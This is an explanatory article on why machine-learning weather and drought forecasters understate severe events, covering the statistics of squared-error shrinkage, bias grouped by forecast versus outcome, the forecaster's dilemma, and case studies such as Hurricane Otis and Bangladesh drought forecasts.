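# Why machine-learning forecasters underpredict severe events, and how the failure is diagnosed and reported

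## Forecasts, severity scales and what underprediction means

Underprediction means forecasting an event as less severe than it turns out to be. It happens in forecasts of storms, droughts, floods and electricity demand. Machine-learning forecasters, which learn from past examples, are prone to it, and they tend to underpredict by more when events are more severe or develop faster.

Hurricane Otis is a well-documented case of underprediction. On the night of 23 October 2023, about 24 hours before the storm reached Acapulco on Mexico's Pacific coast, the US National Hurricane Center expected it to arrive as a tropical storm with winds of 70 miles per hour, according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *Otis teaches a terrifying lesson in rapid hurricane intensification*. People prepare for a storm of that size by securing loose objects outdoors. Otis came ashore as a Category 5 hurricane,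 the top class, with winds of about 160 miles per hour. Destructive potential rises with the cube of wind speed, and the society put that of Otis at 13 times what the forecast had implied. In the center's official report, *Hurricane Otis*, Reinhart and Reinhart (2024) estimate that the winds rose by 90 knots (104 miles per hour) in 21 hours, and report at least 52 deaths and 12 to 16 billion dollars of damage.

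The National Hurricane Center issued a hurricane warning 21 hours before the strong winds began, but it was still forecasting a Category 1 storm. In *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023), the center's director, Mike Brennan, told Axios that his staff had expected a hurricane, but that a Category 4 or 5 has very different effects. Human forecasters and conventional computer models produced those forecasts, so underprediction is older than machine learning.

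### How a model learns, and what it puts out

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Its developers repeatedly run it on past cases, compare its output with what happened, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. They then test it on cases not used in training, because a model can do well on its training cases just by fitting their quirks.

*DroughtCast* (2021) describes a model of this kind for drought in the United States. It takes 30 weeks of weather, soil moisture and past drought maps for each place and predicts the drought level for each of the next 12 weeks. The developers trained it on 698 weekly maps from 2003 to 2020, holding back some regions as well as the years 2007, 2014 and 2017, which contained notable droughts. At 12 weeks ahead, the forecasts accounted for 89% of the variation in drought level in the training cases, 87% in the held-out regions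 and 56% in the held-out years. The held-out regions were probably an easy test because neighbouring places share droughts. The held-out years are much closer to real use, because real forecasts are for years the model has not seen.

A regression model outputs a number and a classification model outputs a category, but in practice the two overlap because a predicted number can be converted into a category. *Machine learning generated streamflow drought forecasts for the conterminous United States (CONUS)* (Hammond, Goodling and colleagues, 2026) forecasts river flow at 3,219 gauges as a percentile, meaning the flow's rank among past flows at that place and time of year. It then converts the percentile into a class: below the 20th is moderate drought, below the 10th severe, and below the 5th extreme. Forecasting the classes directly gave worse results, and *DroughtCast* reports the same. When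 classes are derived from percentiles, a small error in the percentile can put the forecast in the wrong class. If the forecast is the 12th percentile and the river falls to the 9th, the error is only three points, but the forecast has missed a severe drought.

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same moment that together represent the range of possible outcomes. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind ensemble with 64 members, each a possible path for a hurricane. If 16 of the 64 brought hurricane winds to a particular port, the forecast probability of such winds there would be 25%. Probability forecasts need their own scores. Ensembles also differ in the uncertainty they capture. The ten members of *DroughtCast* are copies of one model, trained on the same data with different random settings, so their spread reflects randomness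 in training more than the range of weather that might follow.

Machine-learning models sometimes forecast a more severe event than conventional models do. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) describes the case of Hurricane Isaias, which approached the northern Gulf coast in October 2026. The conventional ensembles, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere, favoured a weaker and slower storm, while the AI ensembles favoured a stronger, faster one and predicted the time and place of landfall more accurately.

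### Three scales of severity

The Standardized Precipitation-Evapotranspiration Index (SPEI) measures drought from the local water balance, which is rainfall minus the water that the air could draw out of soil and plants. It expresses how far that balance is from normal for the place and season, in standard deviations. Zero is normal, -1 or below is drought, and -2 or below is extreme drought. The index is designed to follow a bell curve, with about 16% of values at -1 or below and about 2.3% at -2 or below.

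The US Drought Monitor is a weekly map with categories from D0 to D4. Its authors combine rainfall, soil and river data with reports from local experts, so a model trained on the map is learning to anticipate human judgement as well as the weather. The U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Classification* gives these ranges:

| Category | Description | Percentile for most indicators | Matching SPEI |
|---|---|---|---|
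| D0 | Abnormally dry | 20 to 30 | -0.5 to -0.79 |
| D1 | Moderate drought | 10 to 20 | -0.8 to -1.29 |
| D2 | Severe drought | 5 to 10 | -1.3 to -1.59 |
| D3 | Extreme drought | 2 to 5 | -1.6 to -1.99 |
| D4 | Exceptional drought | 0 to 2 | -2.0 or less |

Drought scales use the same names for different severities. An SPEI of -2 is "extreme" in the usual SPEI classes but "exceptional" (D4) on the Drought Monitor, where "extreme" means D3. University of Maine Cooperative Extension's *US Drought Monitor Categories* puts D3 at once in 20 to 50 years and D4 at less than once in 50 years. In the 698 maps that trained *DroughtCast*, a place in D4 for the nominal 2% of the time would have spent about 14 weeks there, quite possibly all in one episode. Large parts of the Northern Plains had no D3 or D4 in the record before 2017.

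That summer a flash drought, one that intensifies within weeks, struck the region. The first D3 area appeared on the official map on 20 June. The median of the ten members, using data up to 13 June, predicted drought across the region but almost no D3. D4 appeared on 18 July, but the median using data up to 11 July included none. The highest of the ten members did better. Its forecast from the July data included some D4, though over too small an area. Across all the held-out years, the model tended to forecast too little D3 and D4 and too much D0, particularly 8 to 12 weeks ahead.

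The Saffir-Simpson scale rates hurricanes from Category 1 to 5 by maximum sustained wind alone. Category 1 begins at 74 miles per hour (64 knots), Category 3 at 111 and Category 5 at 157. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) gives the average Atlantic season as 14 named storms, seven hurricanes and three "major" hurricanes, meaning Category 3 or above. Category 5 hurricanes are much rarer. Hurricane Polo reached Category 5 on 22 September 2026, the third eastern Pacific storm to do so that season, which tied the basin's record, according to WPLG's *Polo undergoes extreme rapid intensification over the eastern Pacific* (2026). Its winds rose from 35 to 180 miles per hour in about 48 hours. According to Gerard's *Polo undergoes extreme rapid intensification, becomes second most intense hurricane on record* (2026), the models had shown for days that conditions favoured rapid strengthening,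 but none predicted how strong the storm would become or how fast.

D4 drought and an SPEI of -2 are rare by construction, because both compare a place with its own past. The wind scale's Category 5 has the same wind-speed threshold everywhere, so its rarity has to be estimated by counting storms in each basin.

### Measuring a forecast

Lead time is the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it refers to. A forecast issued at noon on Monday for noon on Wednesday has a lead time of 48 hours. Errors usually grow with lead time, so an accuracy figure means little without its lead time.

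A forecast's error means little without a baseline for comparison. The simplest baseline is persistence, which assumes that the latest observed value will not change. For a four-week forecast of river flow on 31 January 2000, Hammond and colleagues use the value observed on 3 January. Persistence is hard to beat in the middle of a long drought but useless for predicting when one will begin or end. Hammond and colleagues' machine-learning models generally did worse than persistence at assigning weeks to drought classes, but better at forecasting onset and termination. Persistence also fails for fast-developing storms. Hurricane Otis's winds rose from 55 to 145 knots in 21 hours, so a persistence forecast made at the start would have been 90 knots too low by the end.

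A skill score is the proportional improvement in error over a stated baseline:

skill = 1 - (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the baseline and negative for one that does worse. For hurricane winds, the National Hurricane Center uses a baseline that combines persistence with how past storms typically behaved. In the five years before Otis, the Center's 48-hour wind forecasts for the eastern Pacific had an average error of 12.8 knots, against 18.6 for the baseline, a skill of 0.31. For Otis, Reinhart and Reinhart report an error of 51.7 knots, against 30.0 for the baseline, a skill of -0.72. Nearly all the computer guidance available to the forecasters also did worse than the baseline.

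The base rate is how often an event occurs in the whole record. When the base rate is low, plain accuracy is a bad measure. Hammond and colleagues point out that a model that never forecast drought would be right 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the threshold.

Two other measures are more informative than accuracy. Suppose a river is in drought in 10 of 100 weeks, and a model forecasts drought in 8 weeks and is right in 6 of them. The hit rate is the share of actual events that the model forecast, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false alarm ratio is the share of forecast events that did not happen, here 2 out of 8, or 25%. The model's accuracy is 94%, only slightly above the 90% that a model would get by never forecasting drought.

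All of these measures need a record of what happened, and for much of the planet that record is partly calculated. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather from observations and a physical model, and developers use it to train AI weather models and to check them. The main one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For a patch of open ocean in 1985 with no ship nearby, ERA5 still gives a wind speed, which its model calculates from observations elsewhere. Direct estimates also have errors. At 18:00 UTC on 24 October, satellite estimates for Otis ranged from 60 to 90 knots, while an aircraft inside the storm found winds of about 100 knots.

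### Two ways to group the same errors

Take ten invented storms, each with a forecast of its maximum wind one day ahead.

| Storm | Forecast (knots) | Observed (knots) | Error (forecast minus observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| B | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 60 | -10 |
| E | 50 | 70 | -20 |
| F | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| G | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| H | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| I | 80 | 90 | -10 |
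| J | 80 | 100 | -20 |

The errors add up to zero, so the forecasts are neither too strong nor too weak on average. Sorting the storms into groups gives two quite different results.

| Group | Storms | Average forecast | Average observed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 50 | A to E | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Forecast of 80 | F to J | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Observed 30 to 50 | A, B, C | 50 | 40 | +10 |
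| Observed 60 to 80 | D, E, F, G, H | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Observed 90 to 100 | I, J | 80 | 95 | -15 |

The bias given the forecast is the average error over cases with the same forecast. Here it is zero in both groups, so when the forecast is 80 knots, the wind averages 80 knots. The bias given the outcome is the average error over cases with a similar outcome. Here it is +10 for the weakest storms and -15 for the strongest, so the forecasts look too mild for the most severe storms. For drought the signs flip because lower values are worse, so a forecast SPEI of -1.4 before an actual -2.1 is an underprediction with an error of +0.7. Both biases are correct for the same ten forecasts, and they differ because the forecasts are uncertain.

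A correction has to be based on the forecast, because the outcome isn't known beforehand. Adding 15 knots to every forecast of 80 would remove the -15 knot error for the two strongest storms, I and J, which averaged 95 knots. But the five storms with that forecast would still average 80, so the new forecast would be 15 knots too high on average. Nobody can correct the forecasts for I and J alone without already knowing which storms they are. If storms with a forecast of 80 had averaged 95 knots, the forecast would be defective and adding 15 knots would fix it.

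Diagnosing, correcting and reporting underprediction all depend on distinguishing cases grouped by forecast from cases grouped by outcome. This is hard because people remember cases for their outcomes. The forecast for Otis was badly wrong, but one storm isn't enough to show whether the center's forecasts run too low. To find out, someone would have to collect every occasion on which the center forecast 60 knots for the following day and check whether the winds that occurred averaged more than that.

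## Why the best average forecast understates severe events

The forecasts for the ten invented storms were right on average at each forecast value, but they were 15 knots too low for the two strongest storms. Any forecaster who has incomplete information and tries to minimize squared error will show the same pattern. The size of the shortfall depends on how much of the variation in outcomes the forecaster can predict.

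### The forecast with the smallest squared error

Developers usually train a regression model to minimize its average squared error, and researchers mostly judge forecasts by the same measure. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, found that 58 of the 63 papers that scored forecasts in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* used squared error.

Suppose that, given the available information, tomorrow's storm has an 80% chance of 50-knot winds and a 20% chance of 120-knot winds. The table gives the average penalty for three possible forecasts under three measures of error.

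| Forecast (knots) | Squared error | Absolute error | Quantile loss at the 90% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 980 | 14 | 12.6 |
| 64 | 784 | 22.4 | 11.2 |
| 120 | 3,920 | 56 | 5.6 |

Squared error favours a forecast of 64 knots, the average of the two possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This kind of average, taken over all outcomes that remain possible given what the forecaster knows, is called the conditional mean. Here it is a wind speed that will not occur, and it is barely half the speed people most need to hear about.

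The same holds for any set of possible outcomes. Let Y be the outcome, m the conditional mean and x any other forecast. The error Y - x is the sum of Y - m and m - x. Squaring that sum and averaging over the possible outcomes gives three terms, one of which contains the average of Y - m. That average is zero, because m is the mean of Y, so two terms are left:

average squared error = (variance of Y around m) + (m - x)²

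The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when x equals m. For the storm, the first term is 784, and a forecast of 50 adds 14² = 196, which gives the 980 in the table.

Minimizing absolute error leads to the median instead. Raising the forecast by one knot reduces the error by one knot if the outcome is above the forecast and increases it by one knot if the outcome is below. The expected error is therefore lowest where the outcome is equally likely to be above or below the forecast. With an 80% chance of 50 knots, the median is 50, so the forecast does not reflect the chance of the dangerous storm at all.

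Quantile loss penalizes underprediction and overprediction differently. At the 90% level, it penalizes each knot of underprediction nine times as heavily as a knot of overprediction, so the best forecast is the lowest value that the outcome has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding, which is 120 knots in this example. Training a model on this loss can therefore produce a severe forecast, but that forecast is a 90th percentile, and four times in five it will be 70 knots too high.

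Replacing squared error with absolute error can make underprediction worse. Rainfall and river flow have many small values and a few very large ones, which puts the median, the best forecast under absolute error, below the mean. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price with a similarly lopsided distribution, the best forecast under absolute error was only 0.455 times the mean. Under absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the observed value, the best forecast was as close to zero as possible. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, absolute percentage error was more common than either squared error or absolute error.

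### How the shortfall grows with severity

The conditional mean splits every outcome into a predictable part, m, and a surprise, Y - m. The surprise averages zero whatever value m takes, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add:

variance of outcomes = variance of forecasts + variance of surprises

Ideal forecasts must vary less than the outcomes unless the outcomes are perfectly predictable. If r² is the predictable share of the outcomes' variance, then r is the correlation between the ideal forecast and the outcome, and the standard deviation of the forecasts is r times that of the outcomes.

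Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, reach the same result from the side of training. They take outcomes with a spread of 1 and a forecast with a fixed correlation r, and let the forecast's spread s vary:

mean squared error = s² + 1 - 2rs

If observations are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an unbiased forecast with standard deviation s and correlation r with the observations has a mean squared error of 1 + s² - 2rs. This error is smallest at s = r, where it equals 1 - r². A forecast with the same correlation but a realistic spread of 1 has an error of 2 - 2r. When r is 0.5, that error is 1, the same as forecasting the long-term average every day. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model to forecast smaller departures from average where it predicts less well.

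Now group the cases by outcome. If forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve and a straight line relates them), the average forecast rises with the outcome along a line. The slope of that line is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the outcomes, which works out at r². For outcomes with long-term mean M:

average forecast at outcome y = M + r² × (y - M)

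average shortfall at outcome y = (1 - r²) × distance of y from M

An outcome twice as far from normal has twice the shortfall. Lee and Chen (2026) derive this in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* for ordinary linear regression, where r² is R². They note that statisticians know well that such predictions are unbiased given the inputs, but have paid much less attention to their bias given the outcome.

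Part of the result holds for any distribution, not just the normal. The error of the best mean forecast is the surprise with its sign reversed, and the surprise is uncorrelated with the forecast, so the covariance between the error and the outcome is minus the average variance of the surprises. A straight line fitted to the errors against the outcomes therefore still has a slope of -(1 - r²), although the true relationship may be curved. Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, study the same pattern in house prices in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor's office uses a machine-learning model to value homes for tax. Such models tend to value cheap homes too high relative to their sale prices and expensive homes too low. This is a question of fairness because it shifts some of the tax burden onto owners of cheaper homes.

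### A drought index with 60% predictable variation

For a drought index such as the SPEI, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an ideal forecaster with an r² of 0.6 produces forecasts with a standard deviation of about 0.77.

| Actual index | Average forecast | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | -0.6 | 0.4 |
| -2 | -1.2 | 0.8 |
| -2.5 | -1.5 | 1.0 |

These are averages, and individual forecasts scatter around them with a standard deviation of about 0.5. When the index is exactly -2, the forecast is -1 or lower in about two-thirds of weeks, so the forecaster usually predicts a drought. The forecast is -2 or lower in only about one in 20 of those weeks.

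The forecasts' reduced spread also affects how often they cross a threshold. The occurrence ratio is the forecast frequency of an event divided by its observed frequency, so a value below 1 means the event is forecast less often than it occurs.

| Threshold | Observed at or below | Forecast at or below | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 15.9% of weeks | 9.8% | 0.62 |
| -1.5 | 6.7% | 2.6% | 0.40 |
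| -2 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.22 |

In 10,000 weeks, the index would reach -2 about 227 times and the forecast would do so about 49 times. Roughly 31 of those 49 forecasts would be right, so the hit rate for extreme drought would be 14%. That is low, even though the forecaster has made the best possible use of the information. The *DroughtCast* forecasts for the held-out years were too mild, as the formula predicts, but that alone doesn't show whether the shortfall was the same size as an ideal forecaster's.

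The bias disappears when outcomes are grouped by forecast. When this forecaster predicts -1.2, the index averages -1.2. Individual outcomes scatter around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.63, so the index has about a 10% chance of reaching -2 or worse, compared with 2.3% in an ordinary week. The forecast therefore implies a higher risk of extreme drought, but a reader who sees only the number -1.2 will miss it.

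*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses supermarket sales to explain why the two groupings disagree. An item that sold nothing on a particular day must have had a forecast above zero, since nobody can forecast negative sales. Every unsold item therefore looks over-forecast, however good the forecasts were. An unusually high sales figure could have come from an item with a very high expected rate or from a more ordinary item that sold unusually well by chance. There are many more ordinary items, so they account for a large share of the high figures and lower the average forecast for those figures. The same happens with droughts of -2. Forecasts near -1 are far more common than forecasts near -2, and enough of them are followed by worse droughts than expected to account for most of the extreme cases.

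As lead time grows, r² usually falls and the forecasts move closer to the mean. With r² at 0.9, the occurrence ratio at -2 is 0.77. With r² at 0.3, it is below 0.01, and the ideal forecaster practically never forecasts extreme drought. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, counted how often weather models forecast record-breaking values over land in 2020. FuXi, an AI model that produces a single forecast, forecast winds above the record at 1,096 combinations of place and time two days ahead, but at only 38 ten days ahead. The count for a conventional physics-based forecast stayed near 4,500, and the count for another AI model, Pangu-Weather, rose slightly. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible future, so it need not shrink towards the average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather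 prediction models*, base much of their case on this difference in the dispute over AI forecasts of record-breaking weather.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually judge forecasts after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this habit penalises good forecasters. The paper compares three forecasters on 10,000 outcomes drawn from a bell curve, with one-third of the variance predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecast the long-term average. The "extremist" always added 2.5 standard deviations to the perfect forecast.

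| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all cases the extremist is about ten times worse than the perfect forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes the extremist does better, and there, as Lerch and colleagues put it, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy." Those outcomes average about 2.1. By the formula, with r² at one-third, the perfect forecasts for them average only about 0.7, which is too low by 1.4. The extremist's forecasts average about 3.2, which is too high by only 1.1.

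Forecasters who give probabilities still have a reason to exaggerate if their forecasts are checked only after disasters. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of a flood and knows the forecast will be checked only if the flood comes. The best strategy is to forecast a flood with certainty, since the 90% of occasions without a flood never count. Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proved a general version of this in 2011, as Lerch and colleagues report: if a score that rewards honest forecasts is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters have a reason to misstate their beliefs. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist again beat the perfect forecaster when both issued full probability distributions and only extreme cases were scored.

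The extremist beats the perfect forecaster on extreme cases only when predictability is weak. When most of the variation is predictable, the perfect forecaster scores better on those cases too, because its forecasts fall only slightly short and the extremist's exaggeration adds more error than it removes. The dilemma is therefore most serious for events that are hard to foresee. One case Lerch and colleagues collect is the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

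Van Velthoven and colleagues give an argument for the underlying selection effect that doesn't assume a bell curve. Given what the forecaster knows, the ideal forecast is the average of every outcome that could follow. If we keep only the outcomes above some threshold, their average must be higher than the forecast, which hasn't changed. Raising the threshold raises that average further, or at least doesn't lower it. Even an ideal forecaster would therefore produce a chart in which the underprediction grows with the severity of the observed event.

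The proof applies to only one forecasting situation at a time. Real charts combine many places and dates, and the mix changes as the threshold rises, so a pooled curve need not climb smoothly. The proof also assumes that the same record is used to pick out the extreme events and to measure the errors, which is not true of every study.

### A storm in the wrong place

When the forecast is a map, uncertainty about where a storm will go has the same effect as uncertainty about how strong it will be. Suppose the air is calm in a row of map squares except for one square with a 50-knot storm. A forecast that puts the storm in the neighbouring square is wrong by 50 knots in both squares, while a forecast of calm air everywhere is wrong by 50 knots in only one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, from ECMWF, the European centre that produces ERA5, points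 out that the misplaced storm has twice the error of the empty map, although most users would find it more valuable. A storm forecast in the right place at the wrong time is also penalized twice.

Now suppose the forecaster knows that a 50-knot storm will strike one of four squares, each equally likely. The table shows the expected total error over the four squares.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error |
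|---|---|---|
| 50 knots in one square, chosen at random | 3,750 | 75 |
| Calm everywhere | 2,500 | 50 |
| 12.5 knots in all four squares | 1,875 | 75 |

Suppose a storm will hit one of four grid squares, each equally likely. A forecast that gets the storm's strength right but guesses its position has a higher expected squared error than a forecast of calm everywhere. The lowest expected squared error comes from forecasting a quarter of the storm's strength in every square, which is the conditional mean for each square and amounts to a moderate breeze across the whole area. Calm everywhere has the lowest expected absolute error, because the storm will probably miss any given square.

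How much smoothing results depends on the size of the weather feature. Picture a regular wave of highs and lows with height A. If the forecast has the wave at full strength but shifted sideways by a distance d, the squared error averaged over the wave is

A² × (1 - cos(2πd ÷ wavelength))

Leaving the wave out gives a mean squared error of A² ÷ 2. A full-strength wave gives the same error when it is misplaced by one-sixth of its wavelength. If a model typically misplaces features by 100 km, including a wave at full strength scores better than leaving it out only if the wave is longer than 600 km. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* to explain why small features fade first. They ran ten AI weather models and found that every one trained on squared error had lost variation at fine scales. This smoothing most weakens the small,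 intense systems that do the most damage.

Subich and colleagues measured the effect in GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. Although its grid squares are about 28 km wide, its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real variation at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more at shorter ones. Its forecast of Storm Eunice in February 2022, made three and a half days ahead, was too smooth and too weak. The researchers also tracked a coarser version through training. For waves of about 400 km, the strength of the forecast waves relative to the real ones soon settled close to the correlation between the two, as in the formula s = r. Most of the smoothing at that scale was therefore what an ideal squared-error forecaster with the same predictive ability would have shown.

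Goeber and Wilson warn in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?* that a forecaster can also smooth a forecast deliberately to lower its error, by blurring the map or running a coarser model. The smoothed forecast varies less than real weather.

### Shortfalls larger than the formula gives

The formula gives the shortfall of an ideal forecaster, and real models can do worse. Suppose a model's forecasts of the drought index correlate with the outcomes as well as before, with r² at 0.6, but have a spread of 0.5 instead of 0.77. At an index of -2, the average forecast is now about -0.8 instead of -1.2. The extra 0.4 of shortfall comes from a defect in the model, not from unpredictability. The defect also shows up when the cases are grouped by forecast, because forecasts of -1 are followed by outcomes that average about -1.5. Scaling up the model's forecasts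 would improve them.

Measurement errors in a model's inputs can also flatten its forecasts. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains that these errors weaken the relationship the model learns, while errors in the recorded outcomes only add scatter. If the input errors have half the spread of the true input values, a fitted straight line has only 80% of its proper slope. The flatter line is still the right one if the inputs are just as noisy when the model is used, and the lost slope is then part of a lower r². If the inputs are cleaner in use than in training, the forecasts stay closer to the mean than they should.

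The formula also doesn't account for errors in the record of what happened. Subich and colleagues compared the data they used as the truth with a separate archive of observed tropical cyclones and found that the storms in their data were too weak. A model could match such data perfectly and still underpredict real cyclones.

A shortfall larger than the formula gives does not always mean the model is bad, because a single r² averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose an ideal forecaster can predict 80% of the variation in slowly developing droughts and 20% in sudden ones. At an index of -2, the average shortfall is 0.4 for the slow droughts and 1.6 for the sudden ones. Someone who applied one overall r² to both would blame the model for the larger shortfall in sudden droughts, even though the information needed to forecast them better wasn't available.

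## Why the worst drought categories are seldom forecast

Drought forecasts usually reach farmers and water managers as categories, and the most severe categories seldom appear in them. This can happen in two ways, even when the model isn't faulty. If the model forecasts a number, that number tends to be closer to normal than the actual drought will be, and it may never cross the boundary of a severe category. If the model gives every category a probability and outputs the most likely one, a rare category can become many times more likely than usual without ever being the most likely.

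### Two ways to lose a category

This section scores the Drought Monitor's categories from 0 for no drought to 5 for D4. The table shows the long-run frequency of each category beside a hypothetical forecast for a county where the soil is drying out.

| Category | Score | Long-run frequency | Forecast probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% | 12% |
| D0 | 1 | 10% | 9% |
| D1 | 2 | 10% | 20% |
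| D2 | 3 | 5% | 22% |
| D3 | 4 | 3% | 20% |
| D4 | 5 | 2% | 17% |

A regression model trained on squared error learns to predict the average score, which is 2.8 here and rounds to 3, or D2. A classification model picks the most likely category, which is also D2, with a 22% chance. Either way, the map shows only D2, so the reader doesn't learn that there is a 37% chance of D3 or D4, or that D4 is more than eight times as likely as usual.

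D4 is especially hard for a regression model to predict, because no higher category exists to offset the milder outcomes in the average. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for D4, 40% for D3 and 10% for D2. A classification model would output D4, the most likely category. A regression model that scores D2, D3 and D4 as 3, 4 and 5 would output the average, 4.4, which rounds to D3.

### How much evidence a rare category needs

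Even strong evidence can leave a rare event unlikely. A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. If a certain mix of dry soil and hot weather is ten times as common before exceptional drought as before anything else, seeing it raises the odds to 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. Exceptional drought is then still about five times more likely not to happen than to happen.

The same evidence has very different effects on events with different base rates.

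| Event | Base rate | Probability once the odds rise tenfold | Rise in odds needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 or worse | 20% | 71% | 4 times |
| D2 or worse | 10% | 53% | 9 times |
| D3 or worse | 5% | 34% | 19 times |
| D4 | 2% | 17% | 49 times |

A forecaster who reports only what is more likely than not would report D2 in this case and leave out D3 and D4. Models trained on absolute error follow the same rule, even without explicit categories, because they learn to predict the median. The median reaches a category only when the chance of that category or worse is at least 50%.

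A county in D4 today will probably still be in D4 next week, so a one-week forecast can easily show D4. Forecasting D4 is harder at longer lead times and when a drought is still getting worse. Developers can weight or resample the training data to make rare categories count for more, but this also changes the forecast probabilities.

### When a 17% chance is enough to act

Whether 17% matters depends on what the user can do about it. Suppose a rancher can buy feed early at a cost C, and that doing so prevents the whole loss L that exceptional drought would otherwise cause.

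| | Exceptional drought | No exceptional drought |
|---|---|---|
| Buy feed early | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Buying feed costs C whatever happens. If the probability of exceptional drought is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Buying is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which gives the threshold:

act when p > C ÷ L

If the feed costs $10,000 and the loss would be $100,000, the threshold is 10%. At a probability of 17%, doing nothing costs $17,000 on average, so the rancher should buy. At the base rate of 2%, it costs $2,000, so the rancher should wait. If early feed would save only $60,000 of the loss, the threshold rises to $10,000/$60,000, or 16.7%, and at a probability of 17% the two choices cost almost the same on average.

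The mistakes this rancher can make are also unequal. Buying feed that turns out to be unnecessary wastes $10,000, while failing to buy before a drought costs $90,000 more than buying would have. Quantile loss at the 90% level penalizes errors in the same nine-to-one ratio, so the most useful single number for this rancher is the 90th percentile of drought severity. A forecast that shows exceptional drought only when its probability passes 50% suits a user whose protection costs half of the loss, but it misleads this rancher because it shows D2 when the right decision is to prepare for D4.

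### Bangladesh: which compression is a defect

Data from Bangladesh can be used to check how far real drought forecasts fall short of ideal ones. Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales*, calculated the SPEI from ERA5 for the country's eight administrative divisions, using windows of three, six and twelve months. SPEI-3, for example, compares the water balance of the latest three months with what is normal for the season. The models trained on months up to the end of 2018 and forecast 2019 to 2024, one to three months ahead, which gives 72 test months per division, or 576 cases per index.

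The study compares five models. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and the other four are neural networks. The CNN detects short patterns in the sequence of months, the Bi-LSTM carries information along the sequence in both directions, and the CNN-BiLSTM combines the two. The CEEMDAN-BiLSTM first splits the index's history into fast and slow components. Training is partly random, so Ahnaf and Sarkar trained each model with five different seeds (starting values for the random numbers). Scores here are averages over the five runs unless a range is given.

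They then chose one model for each index, mainly by its skill one month ahead. In the table, the spread ratio is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the observations, and the slope is that of a straight line fitted to the forecasts against the observations. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the square of the correlation. By the shrinkage formula, this is the slope of an ideal conditional mean with that correlation.

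| Index | Model | Spread ratio | Correlation r | Slope | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEI-3 | CNN-BiLSTM | 0.775 | 0.772 | 0.598 | 0.596 |
| SPEI-6 | Bi-LSTM | 0.941 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.729 |
| SPEI-12 | CNN | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.878 | 0.874 |

For SPEI-3 and SPEI-12, the slope matches r² to within 0.004. When the observed SPEI-3 was -2, the forecast averaged roughly -1.2, which is what an ideal forecaster with this correlation would produce. Forecasts that are closer to normal than the observations therefore do not, by themselves, show a defect in either model. The SPEI-6 model predicted departures from normal that were about 10% too large.

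In all fifteen combinations of model and index, the fitted line was flatter than a one-to-one line, so every model underpredicted the largest anomalies. Only three combinations had a spread ratio below their correlation, which is the sign of too much compression.

A slope that matches r² shows that a model has scaled its own signal correctly, but not whether another model could find a stronger one. Ahnaf and Sarkar suggest adding large-scale climate patterns such as El Niño, which might raise the correlation and with it the slope.

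Predicted changes in the index are a stricter test than predicted levels, because the forecaster already has the latest value. One month ahead, the standard deviation of the predicted changes was 0.581, 0.556 and 0.618 times that of the real changes for SPEI-3, SPEI-6 and SPEI-12. In an ideal forecast, this ratio would equal the correlation between predicted and real changes, which was 0.644, 0.599 and 0.435. The changes predicted by the SPEI-3 and SPEI-6 models were therefore slightly too small. Those predicted by the SPEI-12 model were too large, although the variance ratio for its forecasts of the level matched r² almost exactly.

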